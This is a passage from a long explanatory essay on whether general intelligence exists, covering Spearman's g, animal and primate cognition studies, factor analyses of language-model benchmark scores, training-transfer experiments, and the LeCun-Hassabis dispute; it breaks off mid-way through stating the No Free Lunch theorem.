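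Spearman had worked out a correction for this in 1904 and checked it with a shooting target. A man fired at a series of numbered bands, then repeated the series. His two sets of hits correlated at 0.74. A woman did the same, less accurately, and her two sets correlated at 0.36. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, which is the correct answer because they were both aiming at the same bands.

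If animal tasks have a repeatability of 0.28, the same correction raises the average correlation from 0.185 to 0.66. If the repeatability is 0.15, the result is 1.2, which is impossible for a correlation. The true value is therefore very uncertain, especially since the repeatability figures come from a separate collection of studies. But a low average from such unreliable tests is poor evidence that animals' abilities are unrelated.

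Even a well-supported general factor might reflect something narrower than general ability. Many animal tests require the subject to learn which of two things leads to food. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, points out that performance could correlate across such tests because they all depend on associative learning. But results don't always correlate even across tests that supposedly measure the same ability. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues looked at tests of animals' ability to hold back an impulse and found no clear pattern of correlations that would point to a common ability.

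Critics of Burkart and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about the mind from any such factor. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction rather than a cognitive trait. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Arden did not oppose the research itself, and she and Mark Adams had found a general factor in 68 border collies the year before.

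The critics are right that a general factor can't prove there is a general mechanism, for the same reasons that we can't use human correlations to decide between Spearman and Thomson. Burkart and colleagues partly accept this. They want researchers to check whether an animal's general factor also predicts abilities such as reasoning, as it does in mice, and say that few have done so for primates and birds. But we can still use a general factor to predict one score from another, even if it is only a statistical abstraction.

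### Comparisons between primate species

Researchers also ask whether some species outperform others across many kinds of task. Robert Deaner and colleagues combined results from nine kinds of laboratory task, such as reaching around an obstacle or choosing the odd one out, for 24 groups of primates. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, and the great apes ranked highest. Simon Reader and colleagues collected published reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation and learning from others in 62 primate species. One factor explained 65% of the variation between species and correlated with both brain size and Deaner's laboratory rankings.

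These results fit Kelly's ladder of intelligence much better than his essay suggests. Knowing that a primate species is good at one of these tasks helps us predict how it will do on others. But part of the 65% comes from the choice of species. As Burkart and colleagues explain, the first factor explains more when a sample is more varied, and these samples ranged from lemurs to apes. A comparison of 20 closely related monkeys would probably give a lower percentage.

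One study with a narrower sample, however, found no general factor. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici and colleagues, 2012) analysed individual scores across 17 tasks from 99 animals of seven species, including all four kinds of great ape. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are too erratic to reveal a general factor and that some of the species were too similar overall. Both explanations are plausible, but either would make the theory hard to test with this kind of study.

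Species can differ in both general and specialised abilities. When Herrmann's group compared chimpanzees with two-year-old children, the two did equally well on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but the children did better on social tasks. The nutcrackers likewise outperformed their relatives on tasks about position but not on tasks about colour. A factor that explains 65% of the differences between species leaves about a third for strengths and weaknesses like these.

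### A correlation belongs to a population

Strictly, the statistic *g* describes how the members of a group differ, though people often treat it as a quantity that each individual has. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* notes that *g* is a feature of a sample of people and does not measure how general any one mind is.

If everyone in a town had the same general ability and differed only in particular talents, their scores on different tests would not correlate. There would be no general factor, even though everyone could still hold a conversation, do sums and learn a new game. A general factor can also appear among minds with a very limited range, as it does in mice.

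Correlations can change direction when the population changes. Suppose that skill at arithmetic and skill at conversation correlate at 0.5 among 100 people. If we add 100 identical calculators, each ten standard deviations better than the average person at arithmetic and ten worse at conversation, the correlation in the combined group is about −0.97. Both figures are correct, but the negative one mostly reflects the difference between people and calculators. The correlation of 0.5 is still useful for making predictions about people.

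Less drastic changes also affect how abilities go together. Pitch discrimination correlated at 0.94 with general intelligence among Spearman's musically trained boys, after he corrected for measurement error, but at only 0.72 among people without that training. Herrmann's chimpanzees and children took the same tests, but the chimpanzees' scores formed two factors and the children's formed three. Even when two species show a similar general factor, its causes may differ. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals rely more on associative learning in these tests, while people are more likely to work out rules.

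All four explanations of human *g* depend on how people are made. People's brains might differ in efficiency, their mental processes might serve many tasks at once, or their abilities might develop together over years of childhood. A calculator doesn't develop this way, and its adding circuits aren't used for conversation. None of the four explanations gives us reason to expect that being good at sums will make it good at anything else.

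We therefore can't use the human figure of 40–60% to interpret a squirrel's memory or a machine's score. For a squirrel, we would need to know how place memory correlates with other abilities among squirrels, or across related species if the question is about squirrels as a whole. For a language model, we would need correlations from a population of language models, which researchers have started to calculate from benchmark scores.

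## Whether language models have a general ability

Researchers measure language models with *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. The scores form a grid much like Spearman's examination results, with models instead of schoolboys in the rows and benchmarks instead of school subjects in the columns. Researchers can then correlate the columns and extract a general factor in the usual way.

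Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, did this with scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many of the 3,862 models they started with were slight variants of one another, so they removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose 12 tests that roughly match abilities psychologists measure in people. In one, the model picks the most plausible next event in a short scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog. Others cover arithmetic problems, European history, ethics and law, and health.

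Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests given to people, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance. The correlations are this high partly because models don't get tired, so a test can have hundreds of questions and measure small differences reliably. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a human battery, with none on spatial ability. But even when psychologists give people only verbal tests, the average correlation is between 0.55 and 0.60.

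The names of the tests are a poor guide to which ones correlate. Health and ethics correlated at 0.98, while the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics collection. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" instead of "intelligence" because the scores might reflect what the models had learned rather than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

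### How strong the general factor is

More recent analyses have also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first component explained 79% across 12 benchmarks. Both took their scores from the website Artificial Analysis, so the results are not independent.

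Researchers usually decide how many components to keep by comparing them with components computed from random scores in a grid of the same size. Only one component passed this check in Zhu's data. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first component explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three passed. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the opposite assumption, that every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, and calls it the naive assumption of many leaderboards. None of these data sets comes close to fitting that assumption.

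Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how the same models rank on about 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A mathematics test therefore predicts how models will rank on a coding test nearly as well as another coding test does.

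Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower figure from a component analysis, in which the first component explained about half the variance. That component would explain about 75% if 15 benchmarks all correlated at 0.73. The two analyses used different benchmarks and models, and Epoch had to estimate missing scores for its component analysis. The share of variance is sensitive to choices like these, so a difference of ten or twenty percentage points between studies may not mean much.

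It is also hard to say how many independent test-takers there are, because many models are near copies of one another. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,272 models on 56 subjects, from law to abstract algebra, and found a median correlation of 0.916 between subjects. But about 98% of the models were variants that members of the public had made from a fairly small set of originals. Ilić and Gignac screened out close copies partly by comparing model names, which would miss a copy with a completely different name.

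### Did the general factor shrink?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in language models rose and then fell. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores, because old models were never tested on the new benchmarks and developers stopped reporting scores on the old ones. He therefore did most of his analysis on four benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), sometimes adding a fifth, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

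He divided the models into four periods and found the first component for each.

| Period | Models with all four scores | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the peak came when every developer was improving models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, so all abilities rose together. Developers then began to specialise. The last period includes *reasoning models* such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. They did especially well on hard mathematics and science, and their strengths differed from those of models that relied on knowledge from training.

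The figures for the first and last periods can't support this account. The first period has only three models, so two components can account for all the variance, and the larger must explain at least half of it. Krakauer checked his results against shuffled scores, which have no general factor. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component of the shuffled scores explained at least 64% of the variance about one time in twenty. This would happen more often with only four models, as in the last period, so that period's 64% is weak evidence about whether there was a general factor or how strong it was. Krakauer could not run his check on that period and describes the apparent second factor as suggestive.

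Krakauer's better comparison uses all five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, and both figures passed the check. But seven models are still few, and the share can fall without any specialisation if the models become more alike in overall ability. Suppose five benchmarks depend on one shared ability, which accounts for 90% of the variance in each score. The scores then correlate at 0.9, and the first component explains 92% of the variance. If a later group of models has half the spread in that ability and the same spread in everything else, the correlations drop to 0.69 and the first component's share to 75%. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between Krakauer's two periods, which left less room for the best models to score above the others.

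The earlier period was also longer, at thirteen months compared with six. Krakauer argues that models within a period are close enough in time for general progress to have little effect, but he also estimates that MATH scores were rising by 34 percentage points a year. Progress could therefore have inflated the earlier period's 92% more than the later period's 77%.

As Krakauer added models to the pool in order of release, the first component's share of the variance on the four benchmarks stayed above 90% and ended at 93%. He thinks the early models hide the later decline. That is possible, because the differences between a 2022 model and a 2025 model are much larger than any differences in specialisation. The pooled figure mainly shows that newer models are better at all four tests.

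To remove that effect, he subtracted from each model's score the score that a straight-line trend predicted for its release date. Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others, with an average correlation of 0.71. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77% on the five benchmarks and still passed the check. This is good evidence that the general factor is more than a by-product of release dates, and it doesn't depend on dividing the models into tiny groups.

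Krakauer also removed the general factor and correlated what was left of the scores. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that abilities trade off against one another. But this calculation would produce negative correlations even if there were no trade-offs. His benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25, almost exactly what he found. The two pairs that stayed positive, hard science with competition mathematics (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), are more informative.

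A later and larger set of scores shows no collapse of the general factor. Zhu used a leaderboard from July 2026, almost two years after reasoning models arrived. His 79% comes from 96 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning-effort setting. After he adjusted for release date, still only one component passed the check. The first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range includes no fall at all. His benchmarks differ from Krakauer's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The general factor may have weakened modestly since 2024, but nobody has shown that it has broken up.

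### Correlation without a shared ability

A strong general factor could arise even if models had no general ability. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers improve both by 10 points a year. Individual models land about 5 points above or below the trend, independently for each skill. The two skills then don't correlate among models released in the same month, but they correlate at about 0.9 among models released evenly over five years. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will tend to show high correlations for this reason.

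Adjusting for dates doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can remove too much or too little. If newer models have more general ability, the adjustment removes that difference along with everything else that changed over time. But models from the same month still differ in size and budget, and the adjustment leaves those differences in place. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's general score correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) adjusted scores for model size, and according to Zhu the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A larger model might have more general ability, or it might have room for more separate skills, which could produce a general factor just as Thomson's many small processes could in people.

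Shared training data may also explain why models' scores correlate across subjects. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text that include law, chemistry and computer code. A model that absorbed more of the whole collection would do better in every subject, even if its legal knowledge didn't help it with chemistry, though material that every model absorbed equally could not produce correlations. Krakauer points out that developers also optimise their models for the benchmarks people watch. A company that can afford to do this for one benchmark can usually afford to do it for a dozen, so its model's scores could rise together.

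### The deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only increase that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the rest. Scores still rise together, as they do in the deep world, because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each ability in turn.

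AlphaGo's skill at Go did not help it with anything else. But early language models, which developers trained only to predict the next word of text from the web, began to beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI's component analysis also found a second, much smaller component. It gave positive weights to benchmarks that involve operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights to ones that involve video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and other multi-step tasks, but this had not made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch took this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

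This is only weak evidence, because the component barely stood out from random noise. If the component is real, it rules out the strictest version of the deep world, in which developers can increase only one ability, but there could still be a large shared ability that developers then steer towards one kind of work. Claude models also improved at mathematics over the same years, though more slowly than some other models.

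Zhu found more evidence of structure beyond a single overall score by predicting scores that he had left out of the analysis. A simple average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variance in scores on benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step tool use, while three factors explained 81%. When he used decision trees to make the predictions, the simple average did better than the three factors, but the predictions were less accurate overall. One number accounts for most of the differences between models, and the rest is small but probably not all noise.

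The two worlds lead to different forecasts. In the deep world, work on one skill should bring unexpected improvements in others, including skills that nobody intended to develop. In the contingent world, as Epoch AI puts it, developers must pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. Models could still become better than people at almost everything, but only if the investment continued.

### Training one skill and testing the others

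Experiments on transfer can distinguish the two possibilities, which correlations can't do very well. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared each of more than 20 existing models that were good at mathematics with the model its developers had started from. Some had improved on other tasks, while others had got worse.

Those models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems by two methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here from a larger Qwen model. In *reinforcement learning*, it generates its own solutions, and training makes the approaches that reach the right answer more likely. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of each kind.

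| Version of the model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitating worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to have helped the model with everything. Its scores rose from 42.6 to 57.7 on graduate-level science and from 29.7 to 40.6 on programming. Training by imitation produced almost the same mathematics scores but badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions and answer questions in conversation. Two models with similar mathematics scores could therefore differ greatly in other abilities, depending on how they were trained.

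The averages exaggerate the transfer, though. More than half of the gain in other reasoning came from a single planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Huan and colleagues also tried two ways of training the model to imitate solutions, and both raised that score to nearly 70. The original model had never been trained to answer questions, so it may have failed the benchmark partly because it answered in the wrong form, which almost any further training could fix. Without the planning benchmark, the average gain from reinforcement learning was about 10 points, which is still substantial.

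Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. If mathematics training increased a single underlying ability, both models should have improved on those tasks too. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not improve everything else.

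Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen 240 questions before and after the training, with 16 attempts at each. They used a language model to sort the attempts by strategy, such as checking every case or using a faster search. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The trained model mostly used strategies it already had, but about 13% of its answers used one that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts.

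Cheng and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model chooses each strategy. Suppose a model calculates on 40% of questions, works through the possible cases on 40%, and recalls a similar answer on 20%. Mathematics training rewards the first two strategies, so each rises to 50% and recall disappears. The model then gets better at physics problems that need calculation but can no longer answer history questions that need recall. Transfer to a new task would then depend on whether the task needs the strategies that training rewarded, and on how often the model used them before training.

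Under this explanation, skills are not all separate, because a strategy can be useful in many domains, but no single quantity rises and improves everything. The explanation is a simplified model, and real training could change more than the choice of strategy. Cheng and colleagues also found that training often improved the model's first attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve in 1,024 attempts. However, on one planning task where almost all of the original model's attempts failed, training raised the share of problems Qwen solved in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

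Transfer can also run mostly in one direction. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes training a smaller Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. All four kinds of training improved its mathematics. Its science improved somewhat after training in other domains, but its logic and puzzle-solving improved mainly with training on logic and puzzles. A gain in mathematics was therefore a poor sign of what else had improved.

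Some apparent transfer may come from the model that does the teaching. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies a form of *distillation* in which a small model writes answers and training makes them more like those of a stronger teacher. Training only on programming or science questions generally improved the small model's mathematics, but the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. The small model was probably picking up the teacher's mathematical habits from how the teacher would have answered those questions, rather than getting better at mathematics through programming practice itself.

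These experiments all use models with up to about 14 billion parameters that were already trained on an enormous amount of text. They test what happens when developers add a skill late in training, so they would mostly miss any general ability that models gain earlier, from learning to predict text.

### Putting people on the same scale

Even a strong general factor among language models would not show how they compare with people. A model could score well above the average model on a benchmark and still do worse than an ordinary adult if the average model is bad enough.

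Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score works reasonably well for comparing models with each other, but not for comparing them with people. Most people get nearly perfect scores on certain abstract visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite, so a single score can't show both that a model is better than most people at the science and that it is worse at the puzzles.

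An extension of the index from the end of August 2026 therefore uses four axes: fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps), and older question-answering tests. Each model and each of nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, gets a score on every axis. The four abilities are weighted differently for each benchmark, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one did.

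On scientific knowledge, the best models were probably ahead of every human group, including the committees. This is partly because broad recall raises scores on these tests, since even people with chemistry doctorates got only 43% on one chemistry benchmark. On long tasks, the best models had just about reached the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. People also scored higher on the older tests, but only because nobody had given them to the newest models.

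The results are less certain than they look. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without added assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The final version assumes, rather than finds, that experts are at least as good as average people on every axis. It also assumes that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently and put the best models below the average person on abstract puzzles. Models released since August may also have changed the comparison.

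Even if a single dimension of ability is nearly enough to compare language models with one another, it could be far from enough to compare them with people. A superhuman science score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model is one of the better models at long tasks, but much weaker evidence that it is superhuman at them.

### Evidence that could separate the two worlds

The results so far suggest that language models' skills are partly shared. Mathematics training improved Qwen's programming and science, which would not happen if every skill were separate. But the same training lowered Gemma's scores on many tasks, which is hard to explain if there is only one ability to improve. Finding out how much ability is shared will take evidence other than another factor analysis of the usual benchmarks.

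Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual skill that could not have leaked into their training data. In the deep world, models with high general scores should do well on it. In the contingent world, general scores should predict very little, because no developer would have worked on that skill. Release dates would also be useful, because a skill nobody had worked on should improve from year to year only if it benefited from work on other things.

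Outsiders can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model, because they can't see most of its training data. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks attract attention when the best models fail them, so well-known "unusual" tests would be biased towards tasks where general ability doesn't help. Researchers could reduce both problems by choosing the tasks before trying them on any model and reporting every result.

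Better training experiments would also help. Researchers could train several different base models on one narrow skill and compare them with copies given the same amount of training on something else, as the better studies of brain training do with people. Gains across unrelated tasks in every model would support the view that language models have a general ability. Removing one kind of material from the first stage of training would be even more informative. For example, if a model that had never seen computer code turned out worse at legal arguments, the two skills would have to share something. But this would require training large models from scratch, which few organisations outside the leading developers can afford.

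Developers are paying heavily for specialised training data, including simulated workplaces for particular industries, which they might not need if general ability were enough. But Epoch AI notes that such training could itself transfer well to other work. Developers' internal records could help settle the question by showing how often a model improves at tasks that nobody paid to train it for.

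## Whether a general-purpose mind is possible, and what it costs

Kelly would not have expected language models to have a general ability. The second of his five objections to superhuman AI is that people do not have general-purpose minds and that machines won't have them either. He based this on the claims that the human mind is specialized, having evolved to keep our species alive on this planet, and that a mind that does everything must do each thing worse than a specialist would. Either claim could be true without the other. Human minds might be specialized even if engineers could build a more general one, and a thoroughly general mind could still be worse than a calculator at arithmetic.

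### Is the human mind general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, defended the first claim on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and our feeling of being general is an illusion. In February 2026, he and three co-authors published a fuller version, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper objects that the usual view is circular, because it defines generality by what people can do and then treats people as the model of it.

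Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player of all time. He shows how far a person can get by specialising in chess, yet computers play much better, and writing a program that can beat him is no longer particularly hard. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun's explanation was that people lack the memory and speed to explore many sequences of moves.

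The example shows that human learning in chess levels off well below what a machine can achieve. It is weaker evidence about generality, because how well a mind does one thing is separate from how many things it can do. Unlike Carlsen, the program that beats him cannot hold a conversation.

Tasks that people fail after a small change are better evidence. François Chollet, an AI researcher, gives an example in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map. When there are only a few points, people quickly find routes close to the best, apparently by looking at the layout. When the goal is the longest route instead, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. A mind that solved both problems by general reasoning would have no obvious reason to do so much worse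 on the second. Chollet argues that people borrow abilities that evolved for navigation, where short routes are useful and long ones are not.

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and throwing would probably correlate, and a fit person can do many things that our ancestors on the savanna never did, such as skydiving or playing basketball. But nobody is fit enough to survive on the surface of Venus. He thinks human intelligence likewise extends far beyond the problems that shaped it but covers only a small part of all conceivable tasks.

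### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun on X that he was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, covers every environment that a computer program could describe. Hassabis claimed that a general system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, but he did not claim that people have universal intelligence. His model was the Turing machine, an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and can carry out any step-by-step procedure. He described human brains and the large AI models behind today's chatbots as approximate Turing machines.

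Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it is learning. But he thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. The Decoder quotes Hassabis as saying it is amazing that people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are not general in either sense. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, and think it would make little difference if they were, because real people have limited time, memory and attention. For example, a patient person with enough paper could in principle work through Deep Blue's program by hand, but at one position a minute, without sleep, it would take about 380 years to do what Deep Blue did in one second. Kelly made the same objection in 2017, writing that all computation is equivalent only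 if we ignore time and storage.

Limited memory is an even tighter restriction. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts has to cover 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Most such rules have no pattern that would shorten the list of answers, so storing one would take about 10³⁰ bits, far more than a brain could hold.

No physical system, including a computer, could learn most possible rules. If "general" required that, the word could not distinguish a person from a calculator. Most of those rules are also random noise that nobody would want to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can learn only a tiny fraction of the possible rules, but this does not show how many of the useful ones people can learn.

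### The bee, the beaver and the person

LessWrong's *General intelligence* recounts Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of how bees, beavers and people approach useful tasks. A bee is born with the ability to build hives, and a beaver with an instinct for building dams. A person has no evolved instinct for either job, but can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside to strengthen it. The article also compares people with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours and who seem far worse at learning new domains.

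Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, distinguished two kinds of intelligence. *Dedicated intelligence* is the ability to solve a predefined set of problems, such as those involved in building a hive. *Improvisational intelligence* is the ability to solve new problems. They thought evolution could have produced improvisational intelligence by bundling many dedicated systems and adding ways for them to share information. If so, the human brain's specialised parts don't prevent the whole from being general.

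LeCun could answer that hives and dams are both solid structures, and that our ancestors had plenty of practice handling wood and stone. This reply works less well for algebra, which people have learned and beavers have not, although people took thousands of years to develop it and most need years of teaching to learn it.

### Performing a task and learning a new one

Much of the disagreement arises because "general" can mean either already performing well in many domains or being able to learn new ones. A newborn baby can do very little but has an enormous ability to learn, while a large book of answers covers many domains but cannot learn.

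Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. To measure it, we must consider what the learner knew at the start, how much it practised, and how different the new situations are from the ones it practised on. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after 500 games and the other after 5 million, the first is more intelligent on this definition, at least within that range of tasks.

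To show why skill alone isn't enough, Chollet describes a program that stores a huge number of situations, each with a good action attached. In a new situation, it copies the action stored with the most similar one. With enough examples, such a program could play any video game extremely well, but it would not get better at learning. His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players at a version with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

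Chollet's argument also explains why the same achievement can be good evidence of general intelligence in a person but poor evidence of it in a machine. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that could also be used to learn other things. A program's strength may come from its engineers' knowledge or from more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. Chollet concludes that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence by itself unless the task is to learn new skills across a wide range of domains.

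*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, questions whether our everyday idea of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. The doubt is reasonable, because a doctor who learns slowly but has forty years of experience may be the most intelligent person in the hospital to ask about a rare disease. But the ability to learn is the relevant part for choosing between Hassabis and LeCun, because both emphasise it.

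Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task they can do and to learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. LeCun has since written that real intelligence appears when you solve new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. Hassabis's idea of a system that can learn anything computable is fairly close to this.

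| Question | Goldfeder and colleagues | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Are people good at every possible task? | No | No |
| Does a finite system have to specialise? | Yes | To some degree |
| How widely can people adapt? | Within the range that evolution prepared us for | Extremely widely |
| Should we call human intelligence general? | No | Yes |

The last row is mostly about terminology. LeCun wrote in a follow-up, quoted in Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*, that he objected to using "general" to mean "human level". Goldfeder and colleagues think the wording matters because it affects what researchers aim for. They think researchers trying to copy human abilities would neglect useful tasks that people can't do.

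Neither side has much evidence about how widely people can adapt. Researchers could test how quickly people learn tasks that are less and less like the problems our ancestors faced. The travelling salesman result suggests that even a small departure from those problems can make learning much harder. Piano-playing and linear algebra suggest that people can still learn tasks that are far removed from them.

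A system could meet Goldfeder and colleagues' definition without being generally superior at any one time. If it could learn any human job in a week but forgot the previous job each time, it would beat people at the job it had just learned and lose at nearly everything else. AlphaZero's learning method was somewhat like this, since it mastered three games by producing a separate player for each. General superiority requires one system to have all the abilities at once, and Kelly's second claim is meant to rule out such a system.

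### The argument from trade-offs

Kelly compared a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but only passably. He called it an engineering maxim that "you cannot optimize every dimension", so a mind that does everything can't match specialised agents at their own jobs.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed this argument in *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective that he first published in 2017. He asked readers to imagine a superorganism fitter than every living species in that species' own environment. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria in deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an organism, but Hoel thought that none could exist, because a change that helps in one environment usually does harm in others. He thought the same about minds, and wrote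 that no single brain or network can do all of the following: play perfect Go, spot two matching pixels in the noise on a television screen, tell funny stories, bluff at poker and factor enormous numbers. Specialists would outcompete a generalist that did fairly well at all of these.

Kelly's maxim could mean that a generalist can't beat the best possible specialist in every domain, or that it can't beat people in every domain. General superiority requires only beating people. Suppose the best person scores 60 at some task, the best specialised machine scores 100, and a general machine scores 80. The general machine's breadth has made it worse than the specialist, but it is still superhuman. If the same thing happened in practically every domain, Kelly's maxim would be true in the first sense and the machine would still have general superiority.

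The trade-off could rule out superintelligence only if people were already close to the best any general mind could achieve. Kelly suggested that human intelligence might be at or near the maximum, but offered no evidence beyond the lack of evidence against it. A reader of Hoel's essay pointed out that trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible. Below that limit, a mind can improve at one thing without getting worse at another, as a mind that is useless at everything could. Hoel's superorganism also has to beat every specialist at once, which a superintelligence would not need to do.

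### The No Free Lunch theorem

Hoel, like Goldfeder and colleagues, appeals to a mathematical result that seems to make the trade-off unavoidable. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

The theorem applies to a finite set of options, each of which has one of a finite number of values. A problem is a function *f* that assigns a value to every option. A search algorithm tries an option, sees its value, and uses everything it has seen so far to choose the next one, without trying any option twice. Let *y* be any particular sequence of *m* values. Then for any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

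Σ P(*y* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*y* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

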